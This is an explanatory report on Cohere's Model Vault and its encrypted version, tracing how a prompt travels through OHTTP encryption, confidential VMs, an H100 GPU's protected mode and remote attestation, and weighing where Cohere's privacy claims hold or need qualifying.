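# Cohere's Encrypted Model Vault: AI Inference That Cohere Says It Cannot Read

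## What Cohere announced and what encrypted inference means

Model Vault is a commercial service from the Canadian company Cohere that runs AI models for businesses on hardware dedicated to each customer. On 16 September 2026, Cohere announced that Model Vault could now process prompts inside protected hardware. Cohere says that neither its own staff nor the cloud company that supplies the machines can read the prompts there. Customers of hosted AI usually have to trust a provider's promise of privacy, because the machine that runs the model holds each prompt in readable form and whoever controls the machine can read it. Cohere says its customers can check the promise for themselves.

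### Cohere and the first Model Vault

Toronto-based Cohere builds large language models for companies and governments and makes no consumer chatbot. In a press release about its latest funding round on 29 October 2026, Cohere (2026) reported 300 customers, including the banks RBC and TD, and a target valuation of CAD 35.7 billion. Many of its customers must follow rules about where their data may go. Co-founder Nick Frosst told the Canadian technology publication BetaKit (2026) that most of the really useful data is regulated and can't simply go to "some random data centre somewhere".

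The service is for inference, which means running a trained model on new input to get an output. A business that wanted inference from Cohere could use a shared API, which lets its programs send requests to machines that serve many customers at once. A shared API is quick to set up, but customers compete for the same machines and the provider limits how many requests each can send. The business could also host the model itself, but then it had to obtain and run its own GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic.

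Cohere offered a middle option in its launch post, *Introducing Model Vault* (28 January 2026). Cohere would run the models in a cloud environment it managed and handle upgrades, scaling and availability. Each customer would get its own inference servers, GPUs and load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among the servers.

Accounts differ on how complete the separation was. Cohere wrote that customers share no infrastructure components. According to LeMagIT's *Model Vault*, a French trade report on the launch, the GPUs and inference servers were separate, but customers shared the authentication system, the cluster's nodes, the CPUs and the working memory. LeMagIT gave no source for this detail. Cohere called the service a "logically isolated" private cloud, which usually means that software separates customers who may share physical machines. Cohere's *Model Vault Overview*, as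 it stood on 4 December 2026, still states that customers do not share infrastructure, but its list of dedicated components omits CPUs and memory.

This separation isolated customers from each other but did not hide their data from Cohere, which ran the machines.

### The announcement of 16 September

The September announcement dealt with that second problem. Kerner (2026) reported it in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* for the technology news site VentureBeat, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both in public disputes over what customer data they see and keep. His main source, Cohere's director of serving inference Manoj Govindassamy, told him that "No one, including Cohere", can see or access any customer data, nor can the cloud provider or the cluster operator. He added that every response comes with a report that lets the customer verify the hardware, software and security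 policies in force. Cohere also plans to publish the source code of the full serving stack (the software that loads a model and answers requests) so that outside auditors can confirm that it does not log, export or leak data. On the same day, Cohere signed its merger agreement with the German AI company Aleph Alpha, a deal worth roughly $20 billion that Kerner considered unconnected to the launch.

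"Any customer data" is broader than what Cohere promises in its documentation, which is the better guide to what it is offering. As of August 2026, the promise in Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* covers the contents of prompts and responses. Cohere acknowledges that the name of the requested model, the timing of requests and the volume of traffic remain visible from outside.

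Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had already made a claim similar to the September one at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. In BetaKit's paraphrase, he said that Cohere cannot observe data flowing through its models or shut them off. BetaKit mentioned Model Vault alongside this claim, but mistakenly described it as a set of GPUs inside the customer's environment. Model Vault runs in Cohere's managed cloud, and Cohere's comparison of deployment options lists it separately from "Private" deployment, which runs behind the customer's firewall.

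Gomez's remark fits only the private kind. Cohere cannot switch off a model on a bank's own servers, but it manages every vault. Even for the encrypted version, Cohere's *Security Model* (August 2026) warns that the infrastructure operator can stop or restart the environment. So Gomez was almost certainly talking about customers who run the models themselves. Cohere can't see their data because it doesn't have the machines. The September claim is harder to back up because it covers machines that Cohere does manage.

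### How hardware can keep its operator out

Encryption turns readable data, called plaintext, into ciphertext, which is unreadable without the right key. Model Vault's encrypted version uses pairs of keys. The customer's software encrypts a message with the public key, which anyone may know, and only the matching private key can decrypt it. According to the *Security Model*, the protected environment generates its own private keys and never shares them with Cohere.

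Security engineers distinguish between data at rest (stored on a disk), data in transit (moving across a network) and data in use (being processed by a program). Businesses have encrypted the first two for years, using disk encryption for data at rest and TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web connections, for data in transit. Data in use is harder to protect. While a program works on a prompt, the prompt normally sits in the computer's memory as plaintext.

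In a cloud data centre, this exposes it to several parties. The customer's workload usually runs in a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical machine with others. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines and allocates their memory. Anyone who controls the hypervisor, or the operating system of the physical machine underneath, can ordinarily read whatever data the virtual machine is processing, even if the customer has encrypted the disk and the network connection.

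Confidential computing means processing data so that the machine's operator cannot read it. It depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's owner and operator. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* (August 2026), the processor encrypts the workload's memory with keys that it generates internally and never reveals to software. An administrator who copies that memory gets ciphertext. The processor can also detect tampering, and it destroys the keys when the environment shuts down.

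A confidential VM is a virtual machine that runs entirely inside a TEE. Intel calls its technology for this TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. A confidential VM alone is not enough for a language model, because the prompt also passes through GPU memory. Cohere therefore pairs it with an Nvidia GPU that has its own confidential-computing mode, and the link between the two is encrypted.

A distant customer can't see whether any of this is in place, so the system uses remote attestation. The hardware signs a report of which machine and software are running, and the customer's software checks the report before sending a prompt.

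### The model still works on plaintext

Readers could naturally take "Encrypted" in the name to mean that the model computes on ciphertext and never has the readable prompt. Some of Cohere's wording encourages this reading. Its *Encrypted Vault Overview*, as of 17 November 2026, says that "everything stays encrypted end to end" inside the protected hardware.

The model computes on plaintext, not ciphertext. It produces an answer by doing arithmetic on numbers that represent the words of the prompt, and that arithmetic requires the unencrypted numbers. Cohere is more exact in its August FAQ: "Plaintext exists only inside the TEE, only for the duration of the request." Govindassamy gave Kerner the same account.

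Software on the customer's side encrypts the prompt with the vault's public key before sending it, so the network and the load balancer carry ciphertext. Inside the TEE, software decrypts the prompt with the private key, runs the model, and encrypts the answer before it leaves.

Memory encryption is a separate layer. According to Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management*, the confidential VM encrypts its memory with keys that never leave the processor. The processor has to decrypt each piece of data to compute with it. Cohere describes the link to the GPU as encrypted, but says only that the GPU itself runs in confidential-computing mode.

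The customer therefore relies on the chips to keep the plaintext from the operator and on the software inside the TEE not to pass it on. Memory encryption does not stop a program inside the TEE from writing prompts to an outside log, so the source code matters to the claim as well as the hardware.

Homomorphic encryption, by contrast, computes on the ciphertext itself. A simple scheme might let a computer combine the ciphertexts of 2 and 3 into a ciphertext of 5 without learning any of the three numbers; fully homomorphic schemes extend this to arbitrary calculations. The customer would not have to trust the operator's hardware to keep the data secret. But homomorphic encryption typically takes several orders of magnitude more computation than the same calculation on plaintext. Confidential computing avoids most of that extra computation, but the customer has to trust the chip.

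### Standard and Encrypted Vaults compared

Cohere now sells Model Vault in two versions. The Standard Vault is the January 2026 service with later additions, and the Encrypted Vault adds confidential computing and attestation. Customers create and manage both in the same web application. The table is based on Cohere's documentation and product posts from November and December 2026.

| | Standard Vault | Encrypted Vault |
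|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Cohere, on dedicated infrastructure | Cohere, on dedicated infrastructure |
| Protection in transit and at rest | Yes | Yes |
| Protection in use | No | Yes |
| Remote attestation | No | Yes |
| Retention of prompts and responses | None by default | None by default |
| How the customer connects | Directly to the vault's address | Through Cohere's client proxy, which checks attestation and encrypts requests |
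| Regions | United States, European Union, Canada | United States; the other two "coming soon" |
| Models | Cohere's models, including its main Command family, and a wide range of open models | A narrower range, without Command |

Both versions in the table come with what Cohere calls Zero Data Retention, but they don't offer the same protection. In a Standard Vault, it is a promise about what Cohere does with prompts after the model has processed them. The plaintext still passes through memory that the machine's operator could read, and the customer relies on Cohere and the cloud provider not to read it. The Encrypted Vault is supposed to make them unable to.

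The most obvious drawback of an Encrypted Vault is its limited choice of models. According to Cohere's *Supported Models* (November 2026), every model in an Encrypted Vault runs on a single Nvidia H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which rules out the largest ones. A bank that wants a Command model to draft its documents has to use a Standard Vault or run the model itself.

### Beta or finished product

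Cohere's descriptions of the Encrypted Vault's release status are hard to reconcile. In the August FAQ, Cohere described it as "currently in beta" and asked anyone who wanted to join to contact the company. On 16 September, Govindassamy called it "newly available", and Kerner reported that it had gone live that day. But on 22 October, Cohere announced a "public beta" on Nvidia H100 GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The text of that post is in Releasebot's *Cohere Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements.

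A product can be available while still in beta, so Govindassamy's statement could have been true. Most likely, Cohere admitted customers on request in the summer, began promoting the feature in September, and opened the beta to everyone in October. Still, someone who read only the September coverage would not have known that the product was in beta.

The beta label then dropped out of use. In a post of 3 November that Releasebot also reproduces, Cohere wrote that the encrypted version was "live in the US" and "available today". The *Encrypted Vault Overview* of 17 November does not mention a beta, nor do the release notes on Cohere's documentation site as of 24 November or the *Model Vault Overview* of 4 December.

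None of these texts announces general availability either, the usual term for the end of a beta. Cohere used that term for its search model Rerank 5, which it declared "generally available" on 21 October, the day before it announced the public beta. As of early December 2026, customers can create an Encrypted Vault in the United States, and Cohere has stopped calling it a beta without announcing that the beta is over.

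## The design documents: how a request travels and who can read it

Cohere's documentation is detailed enough to trace one request through an Encrypted Vault. Suppose a bank runs gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in an Encrypted Vault in the United States, and a loan officer asks it whether a borrower's file meets the bank's lending rules. The prompt contains the whole file, including the borrower's income, debts and home address.

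Cohere and Nvidia wrote most of the documents that describe how a request travels, so the documents are evidence of the intended design, not of what the machines do. Academic researchers have examined some of Nvidia's part of the system.

### On the bank's own machine

The prompt starts as plaintext in the bank's application, which has to send it through Cohere's client proxy. The proxy comes in two forms, according to Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API* (16 November 2026).

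One form is tng-ingress, a container (a program packaged with everything it needs to run). The bank runs it on its own machine and points its application at the container's local address instead of the vault's. The application makes what looks like an ordinary unencrypted request, so the application can be written in any programming language. The other form is conseel, a Python package that runs inside the application. It replaces the component that sends web requests with one that encrypts them first, and it works with Python libraries built on httpx, a common tool for making such requests.

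Conseel encrypts the prompt before it leaves the application, whereas the container receives it as plaintext over a short local connection. In Cohere's example command, the container accepts connections only at 127.0.0.1, an address that other machines can't reach. A bank that instead ran one container for a whole office would send loan files across its internal network in readable form unless it added its own encryption.

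Both forms follow the same sequence. The proxy fetches the vault's public key and signed evidence about the hardware and software. It checks that the evidence matches an approved policy and that the key belongs to the machine in question. It encrypts the prompt only after both checks pass, and it sends nothing if either fails.

Cohere probably built the container on Inclavare Containers' *Trusted Network Gateway* (TNG, 2024), an open-source program that combines attestation with OHTTP. The client-side half of TNG is called its "ingress", and Cohere uses "tng" in the container's name and in a header on the vault's responses. These names are the only evidence that Cohere used TNG.

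### How OHTTP encrypts the prompt

The proxy uses Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP) to encrypt each message for the vault, so the load balancer can forward it without decrypting it. Ordinary web encryption would not be enough, because a TLS connection to a large service often ends at the load balancer, which then holds the plaintext.

OHTTP, defined in the internet standard RFC 9458 (2024), was originally designed to hide who is sending a request. An independent relay receives the sender's network address and the encrypted request, which it can't read. It forwards the request without the address to the server, which decrypts it. Cohere runs both the load balancer and the vault, and each vault has only one customer, so the bank gets no anonymity. Cohere doesn't promise any and uses OHTTP for the encryption.

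That encryption follows another standard, RFC 9180 (2022), which defines a hybrid method. Public-key arithmetic is too slow for long texts, so the two sides use it only to agree on a secret. They then turn the secret into a symmetric key (one key that both encrypts and decrypts) for a much faster cipher.

A version with tiny numbers shows how they can agree on a secret without sending it. Everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23.

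1. The vault picks a private key, 6. It raises 5 to the power 6, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, 8. That is its public key.
2. The proxy picks a random number for this request alone, 15. It raises 5 to the power 15 and keeps the remainder in the same way, which gives 19.
3. The proxy raises the vault's public key, 8, to the power 15. The remainder is 2.
4. The proxy derives a symmetric key from the 2, encrypts the loan file with it, and sends the ciphertext together with the 19.
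5. The vault raises 19 to its private key, 6. The remainder is again 2, so the vault derives the same symmetric key and decrypts the file.

An eavesdropper sees 8, 19 and the ciphertext, but needs the 6 or the 15 to get the 2. With numbers this small, anyone could find those by trial and error. Real systems use far larger numbers, usually on elliptic curves, which makes trial and error hopeless. The cipher also detects tampering, so the vault rejects any ciphertext altered on the way.

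The proxy picks a new number for every request, but the vault keeps the same private key for some time. Someone who recorded the bank's traffic and later obtained that key could decrypt every request sent under it, and the replies too, because the reply keys come from the same shared secret. Cryptographers call this a lack of forward secrecy. The usual remedy is to replace the vault's key often and delete the old one.

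### How the vault makes and shares its keys

Cohere wrote in August that each confidential VM generates its own OHTTP key pair when it boots. The private key stays in the VM's protected memory, and the proxy checks signed evidence that covers the public key. Cohere says the VM rotates its keys "periodically" but doesn't give an interval. With the interval, the bank could work out how many of its requests a single stolen key could expose.

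A busy vault has several replicas, which are copies of the model running on separate machines. The proxy encrypts the prompt before the load balancer picks a replica, so if every replica had a different private key, most of them could not read the request. A VM therefore shares its OHTTP keys with other VMs, but only with those that have passed attestation. Cohere reasons that any machine holding a shared key must have passed, but this is true only as long as no key has leaked.

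Sharing also complicates Cohere's August statement that the keys "never leave" the TEE's hardware boundary. A shared private key leaves the machine that generated it, so the statement is accurate only if the boundary includes every attested machine in the vault. A key stolen from any of them would decrypt requests to all the replicas that share it.

Cohere has published little about how the key moves between machines. In August it referred readers to its page on attestation for the full procedure. By 16 November, Cohere's *Remote Attestation* gave only the outcome, that OHTTP keys stay inside attested environments and neither Cohere nor the host can get them. An auditor would want to know how one replica checks another and what encrypts the key in transit.

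### From the load balancer to the confidential VM

The encrypted loan file now crosses the internet to the load balancer, which uses the request headers to pick a replica. Cohere leaves the model name readable in those headers, so they show that someone at the bank is using gpt-oss-20b. The load balancer receives the question and the file only as ciphertext.

The confidential VM on the chosen machine decrypts the request with its private key. The loan file now exists as plaintext outside the bank for the first time. The processor's memory encryption then protects the file in place of OHTTP.

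*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), a study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, explains that each confidential VM has its own temporary memory key. A circuit on the processor chip uses this key to encrypt data going to the memory modules and decrypt it when it returns, so the inference software in the VM needs no changes.

A hypervisor could also try to read the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the numbers it is working on. The processor saves them when the hypervisor pauses a virtual machine to let others run, which happens regularly. Govindassamy told Kerner that the hardware protects the registers as well.

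### Across to the GPU

The loan file now has to reach the GPU, but the CPU blocks all outside devices, including the GPU, from the confidential VM's private memory.

Nvidia describes the solution in a technical post on the H100. Nvidia's driver runs inside the confidential VM. It encrypts the data and places it in a bounce buffer, a region of ordinary memory that the GPU can read. The GPU copies the encrypted data and decrypts it internally. The hypervisor can also read the bounce buffer, but the data there is encrypted. The driver also encrypts and signs the commands and small programs it sends to the GPU.

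The key for this link is separate from the OHTTP keys and the memory key. When the confidential VM starts, the driver and the GPU establish a shared secret through the same kind of exchange as in the example with 5 and 23. They use SPDM, a standard protocol that lets hardware components authenticate each other and set up encrypted connections. According to Gu and colleagues, separate session keys for different kinds of traffic are then derived from that secret.

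Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains how the link resists interference. The cipher is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. It combines the key with a counter that goes up with every message, so the same loan file sent twice produces two different ciphertexts. Each message carries a tag that depends on the key and the contents. If the hypervisor changes the ciphertext, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. The hypervisor can't replay an old message either, because the receiver keeps its own count, which has already passed that message's number.

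Inside the GPU, the loan file is plaintext again. The H100 reserves most of its memory as a protected region (90% in Gu and colleagues' example). Hardware firewalls block direct access to this region from outside, and all data must enter or leave through the encrypted channel. The GPU also hides most of its control registers from the host machine and turns off the performance counters that could reveal what it is doing.

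### Does the H100 encrypt its memory?

One line in Cohere's August documentation doesn't fit this account. The list of keys that protect a vault includes "Memory-encryption keys (CPU and GPU)", which implies that the GPU encrypts its memory as the CPU does. Every model in an Encrypted Vault runs on an H100, so this is true only if the H100 encrypts its memory.

Nvidia states that the H100's on-package memory "is not encrypted". Gu and colleagues also concluded that the chip relies on access control alone. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a version of the study for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) repeat that the GPU can only work on data that is in its memory as plaintext. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, gives speed as the reason for leaving the memory unencrypted. A model reads its weights (the numbers it learned in training)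 from GPU memory for every piece of text it produces, and encrypting each of those reads would, according to the paper, slow the model down far too much.

Nvidia's writing may have contributed to the confusion, because Nertney mentions keys "used to encrypt/decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories". He and Cohere most likely both meant the session keys that encrypt data entering and leaving the GPU.

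The two chips differ in this way partly because their memory is in different places. CPU memory usually comes in modules on the motherboard, where someone with access to the machine can attach a device to the wires. The H100's memory is inside the same sealed package as the chip. To read it directly, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections, which Gu and colleagues say would carry a high risk of destroying the chip. Nvidia excludes such attacks from its security promises.

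As long as the protections work, the operator can't read the bank's loan file on either chip. If someone got past the protections on CPU memory and copied it, they would still need the key to read the file. But the firewall is the only barrier on the GPU, so a flaw in it would expose the plaintext.

Newer GPUs may change this, but the sources disagree on which ones. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of speed and cost, says Nvidia's later B100 encrypts its memory, whereas *CloakLM* says memory is unencrypted on both the H100's generation and the next, Blackwell. In release notes from August 2025, Nvidia (2025) mentions memory encryption for one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are external, but not for the B200, a close relative of the B100. That omission is weak evidence for *CloakLM*'s account. Cohere currently uses neither the B100 nor the B200.

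### The reply, and what stays behind

The answer goes back the same way. The GPU encrypts its output with a session key and puts it in the bounce buffer. The confidential VM copies the output from the buffer, decrypts it, and then encrypts the finished reply for the bank.

OHTTP doesn't require the bank to hold a permanent key pair, though Kerner's statement that only the user can decrypt the reply, "using their keys", could suggest otherwise. Under RFC 9458, the vault derives a new symmetric key from the secret it already shares with the proxy and a fresh random value it sends with the reply. The proxy derives the same key, decrypts the reply and passes it to the bank's application as plaintext.

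Under Cohere's promise of Zero Data Retention, the vault should keep nothing. In August, Cohere described what happens when this setting is enabled, which suggests that customers could use the vault without it. By 20 November, Cohere said the setting was on by default.

The vault's disk design partly supports the promise. The confidential VM starts from a read-only disk image containing its operating system and other software. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* (17 November 2026) says that a Linux feature called dm-verity checks this image for changes. Dm-verity divides the disk into blocks and computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each. It then hashes groups of those hashes, repeating until a single root hash remains. Linux recomputes a block's hash whenever it reads the block, and a changed block no longer matches its stored hash. The signed evidence covers the root hash, so the bank's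 proxy would refuse to connect to a vault with a different disk image. A separate policy restricts which containers and processes can run.

These measures keep out unapproved software, but approved software could still send prompts to an outside log without touching the read-only disk. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, its general guidance on confidential AI systems, lists "payload logging by the application itself" among the things such systems do not protect against. Cohere's claim about the disk is also narrow. It says the vault doesn't write prompts and responses to lasting storage "in plaintext", which would allow encrypted copies, and only the retention promise rules those out.

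The GPU's firmware erases its memory before another virtual machine can use it. This is essential because, without encryption, the bank's leftover data would be readable.

### What each party can see

The table combines Cohere's August documentation with Nvidia's description of the bounce buffer. It covers the case where the design works and the bank runs the client proxy itself.

| Party | What it can see | What the design hides from it |
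|---|---|---|
| Cohere | The model name and other routing headers; the timing and size of messages; speed and hardware use | Prompts, replies and private keys |
| Cloud provider | Whatever the load balancer can read; encrypted CPU memory; ciphertext in the bounce buffer; timing and size | Prompts, replies and private keys |
| Load balancer and network | OHTTP ciphertext; routing headers; timing and size | Prompts and replies |
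| Other tenants | Nothing, according to Cohere | The vault's data and traffic |

Other tenants are the easiest to exclude. A second customer's virtual machine would not have the key to the bank's memory, even if it ran on the same processor.

An observer can still infer something about the bank's business from the visible details. For example, a burst of long requests at the end of a quarter might mean the bank is reviewing its loans.

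### What the customer still has to trust

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the confidentiality promise to hold. Cohere listed these parts in August:

- the CPU's hardware and firmware
- the Nvidia GPU's hardware and confidential-computing firmware
- Intel Trust Authority, an Intel service that checks attestation evidence
- the build process that produces the VM image and registers its measurements
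- the container policy and the VM's startup settings
- the containers that run inside the confidential VM
- the customer's own environment

A second list names what the customer doesn't have to trust, and it begins with Cohere and the cloud provider. Both entries need qualifying.

The software inside the vault, which Cohere writes, handles the loan file as plaintext. In November, Cohere acknowledged that such code is part of the trusted computing base, but argued that customers can inspect it instead of taking Cohere's word for it. So the bank has to trust Cohere's code, or someone who has checked it, but doesn't have to trust Cohere's employees to resist looking at its data.

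Cohere ran its October public beta in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A Microsoft administrator likewise can't read the confidential VM's memory, but the bank still depends on Microsoft's firmware. Cohere says confidential VMs on Azure use a paravisor, which is Microsoft firmware that runs beneath the VM's operating system and provides some of its virtual hardware. Cohere had already noted in August that some of the cloud platform's components are closed source and that customers must trust them.

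The August list is also out of date for these machines. The Azure confidential VMs in Cohere's documentation use AMD processors. As of November, the client proxy checks AMD's evidence itself and uses an Nvidia service to check the GPU. A bank on Azure would therefore rely on Cohere's proxy and the Nvidia service for these checks, not on Intel.

The proxy deserves attention even though it runs in the customer's own environment. It handles every prompt and reply as plaintext outside any TEE, and Cohere writes it and publishes the updates. The example command in Cohere's November instructions fetches the newest version, though Cohere advises production users to specify a fixed version. A bank that ignored this advice could run new code on its loan files before anyone there had reviewed it.

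### The demo proxy

Cohere also offers to run the proxy itself, so a customer can try an Encrypted Vault without installing anything. The customer sends requests as if to a Standard Vault and adds one header, X-Cohere-Demo-Encrypt, with the value 1.

The loan file then reaches Cohere's proxy before OHTTP encryption. TLS can protect it on the way there, but the proxy has to read the file to encrypt it for the vault. Cohere's proxy also checks the attestation evidence on the bank's behalf, so the bank again has to trust Cohere about what is running. The rest of the route is still encrypted, but a promise that Cohere can't read the data no longer means much when the data passes through Cohere's software in readable form.

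Cohere describes the option as "strictly for demo purposes", warns that it requires trust in Cohere, and keeps it off unless a customer asks for it. The danger is that someone forgets to turn it off. While it is on, a developer at the bank could bypass the local proxy by adding a single header, and the application would still work normally. It would be safer for the bank to try the option only with invented loan files, and to have Cohere disable it before any real ones go in.

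## What an attestation report proves

The bank's client proxy encrypts a loan file only after checking signed evidence about the machine at the other end. According to Cohere, the evidence should establish whether the hardware is a genuine TEE, whether its security settings are right, and whether it has loaded the expected code. The code is the hardest to verify because software could provide false information about itself. Evidence about the code therefore has to come from something that was running before the software started.

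### How a computer measures its software

A measurement is a hash of software or settings, the same kind of fingerprint that dm-verity computes for blocks of the vault's disk. Changing one character in a file produces a completely different hash.

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general architecture of remote attestation for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. In a layered system, each stage of startup measures the next stage before starting it. Code that is hard to change measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel can then measure applications. A tampered kernel can't hide its own measurement, because the bootloader recorded it before the kernel ran.

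The record also has to survive whatever runs later. The system therefore keeps it in registers that software can add to but can't set to a value of its choice. Each addition follows the same rule:

new value = hash(old value joined to the hash of the next component)

Real hashes in these systems are 64 or more characters long, but two-digit numbers can show how the rule works. Suppose the hash of a number is the remainder after dividing it by 97, and the hashes of the firmware, the kernel and a settings file are 12, 35 and 58.

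1. The register starts at 00. Joined to 12, this gives 0012, and the remainder is 12.
2. The kernel comes next. 12 joined to 35 gives 1235, and the remainder is 71.
3. The settings file comes last. 71 joined to 58 gives 7158, and the remainder is 77.

Suppose someone alters the kernel, so its hash is 36 instead of 35. The second step gives 1236, which leaves 72. The third gives 7258, which leaves 80. The final value is now 80 instead of 77, even though the firmware and the settings file are the same. The order also matters, so loading the original kernel before the firmware would give 21.

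An attacker could easily cheat this toy version by altering the kernel and then swapping in a settings file with the hash 55, because 7255 leaves 77 again. With a real hash function, finding a file that cancels out an earlier change would take an impossible amount of computation.

### What the CPU's report covers

Cohere supports two kinds of confidential VM, and they record their startup in different places. The table follows Cohere's documentation of 17 November.

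| What the system measures | AMD SEV-SNP on Azure | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| The first firmware to run | Launch measurement | MRTD |
| Firmware configuration | Not listed separately | RTMR0 |
| Disk partition table | PCR5 | Not listed separately |
| Kernel and operating-system image | PCR4 and PCR11 | RTMR1 and RTMR2 |
| Startup files and kernel settings | PCR9 | RTMR1 and RTMR2 |
| Container policy and VM configuration | PCR8 | Not listed separately |
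| Inference software and its configuration | Through the disk image and container policy | RTMR3 |

PCR9 covers more than its entry suggests, because the kernel settings include the dm-verity root hash for the whole read-only disk.

On Azure, the AMD processor's launch measurement covers only Microsoft's paravisor. The paravisor provides a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that many PCs use to store measurements. The virtual TPM holds measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs) and signs their values with its own keys. The AMD report contains data that links the report to those keys.

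AMD's hardware therefore attests to the paravisor, and the paravisor's virtual TPM attests to the rest. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM depends on other components to supply its measurements. A flaw in the paravisor could therefore let false values into the record, even if the AMD chip worked perfectly.

Intel's processor records MRTD while it builds the confidential VM. The firmware and operating system then extend the four runtime measurement registers (RTMRs). Cohere chose to use RTMR3 for the inference software. Intel's *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026) describes that register as "reserved for special usage", and the sample shows only zeros for it, which usually means nothing has extended it. A vault's report with zeros there would contain no separate record of the inference software.

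Cohere's November list of measured items doesn't mention the model's weights. In August, Cohere wrote that changing the model changes the measurements, so the weights may be measured as part of a larger item. Measuring the weights matters mainly for confirming that the bank gets the model it asked for, since the surrounding software is what could copy a prompt elsewhere.

The report also covers settings, which can undo the protection even when all the software is correct. Intel warns that a TDX machine in debug mode lets the host read the VM's private memory, so the proxy must confirm that debugging is off. On AMD machines, Cohere also tells customers to check that the settings forbid moving the VM to another host and that the firmware meets the policy's minimum version. Another setting shows whether programs can share a processor core, which can let one program learn about another.

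### What the GPU's report covers

The H100 produces its own signed report on its firmware and driver. Cohere relies on the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) to check it on both AMD and Intel machines. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, writing for Intel and Nvidia, describe the steps:

1. NRAS receives the GPU's report.
2. It fetches the expected measurements, called reference values, from another Nvidia service.
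3. It checks the signatures and asks a third Nvidia service whether the certificates behind them are still valid.
4. It compares the report with the reference values and returns a signed result.

The customer can see the result for each GPU, including the GPU's model and driver version and whether secure boot was on and debugging was off. Nvidia says NRAS itself runs in an attested enclave, a TEE that protects a single program or service.

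The reference values are public, and an IETF wiki explains how to query Nvidia's service for them. An outside researcher could therefore repeat the comparison, although the result would still depend on Nvidia having published the right values.

The check also gives Nvidia some information. Nvidia's privacy notice says the company collects IP addresses and the GPU's unique identity. On the AMD route, the proxy contacts NRAS from the bank's environment, so Nvidia can probably see that the bank is checking a particular GPU, but it doesn't receive the loan file.

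### Two ways to check the evidence

In RFC 9334's terms, the attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier judges the evidence, and the relying party uses the verdict to decide whether to trust the attester. Here the vault is the attester and the bank's proxy is the relying party. The verifier compares the evidence with an attestation policy, a list of accepted measurements and settings that Cohere writes and publishes.

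AMD vaults use what the standard calls the background-check model, after the way an employer checks a candidate's history with former employers. The proxy asks for evidence and has it checked:

1. The proxy sends the vault a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
2. The vault returns its OHTTP public key with fresh evidence that includes the nonce.
3. The proxy checks the CPU evidence against AMD's certificates. It sends the GPU evidence to NRAS and checks Nvidia's signature on the result.
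4. The proxy compares the results with the attestation policy and refuses the connection if anything fails.

Without the nonce, a dishonest host could record the evidence from an approved vault, load different software, and replay the recording. The host can't know the nonce in advance, so an old recording won't contain it. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives the same reason for using a nonce in a related system, where the verifier controls the key to an encrypted model.

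In the usual background check, the relying party forwards the evidence to a separate verifier. RFC 9334 also allows one machine to be both relying party and verifier. Cohere's proxy fills both roles for the CPU but leaves most of the GPU check to Nvidia.

Intel vaults use the passport model, named for the way a border officer relies on a traveller's passport instead of repeating the checks the government made before issuing it. The vault's passport is a signed token from Intel Trust Authority, a free verification service that Intel runs separately from the cloud providers.

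Intel sends the vault a nonce, and the vault replies with its evidence. According to Intel (2026), its service checks the CPU evidence, forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS, and puts both results in one token. The vault gives this token to the bank's proxy, which checks Intel's signature and the expiry time.

The proxy sends no nonce of its own on this route, so it relies on the token being recent. Cohere says tokens last "only a few minutes", and Intel's sample token lasts 300 seconds. An attacker could present a stolen token before it expires, but would need the vault's private key to read anything the proxy sent.

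### An Intel token is not always a pass

Cohere writes that Intel issues no token if the evidence fails the policy. According to Intel's *Attestation Policies V2* (2024), this is true only if the request includes an option called PolicyMustMatch. By default, Intel's service issues a token unless an error occurs, and lists which policies matched and which didn't. Intel's sample has two matched policies, two unmatched ones, and a GPU whose measurements failed the comparison.

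Cohere's statement is correct if its vaults always use that option. The proxy also checks that the policy matched, so it should reject a failed result even if Intel issues a token.

However, the proxy also has to check that the matched policy is the approved one. Cohere calls a "non-empty set of matched policies" the most important signal, but Intel lets each customer upload its own policies. A dishonest host could write a lenient policy and get a token showing that its software matched it. The token includes a hash of each policy, so the proxy could detect the substitution by comparing that hash with the approved policy's hash. Cohere says the proxy checks measurements against "the approved policy" but doesn't say whether it compares the hashes.

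Intel also warns customers never to rely only on its built-in policy. That policy mainly checks that the evidence is verifiable and doesn't check whether the machine is trustworthy.

### Whom each route requires the bank to trust

| | AMD: background check | Intel: passport |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the CPU evidence | The proxy, in the bank's environment | Intel Trust Authority |
| Who checks the GPU evidence | Nvidia | Nvidia |
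| Whose CPU hardware the bank trusts | AMD's | Intel's |
| What shows that the evidence is recent | The proxy's nonce | The token's expiry time |
| Whether an outsider can verify the token later | No | Yes |

The bank has to trust the proxy's code on both routes, but the proxy does more of the checking on the AMD route. A mistake in how it interprets AMD's evidence could make it accept a machine it should reject. On Azure, the bank also relies on Microsoft's paravisor to record the startup correctly.

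The Intel route moves the difficult checks to a service that Intel maintains. Intel calls the service a neutral third party, which is fair with respect to cloud providers, but Intel also makes the processor being checked. Although the bank already has to trust Intel's chip, this route makes it rely on an additional Intel service that could fail or be compromised.

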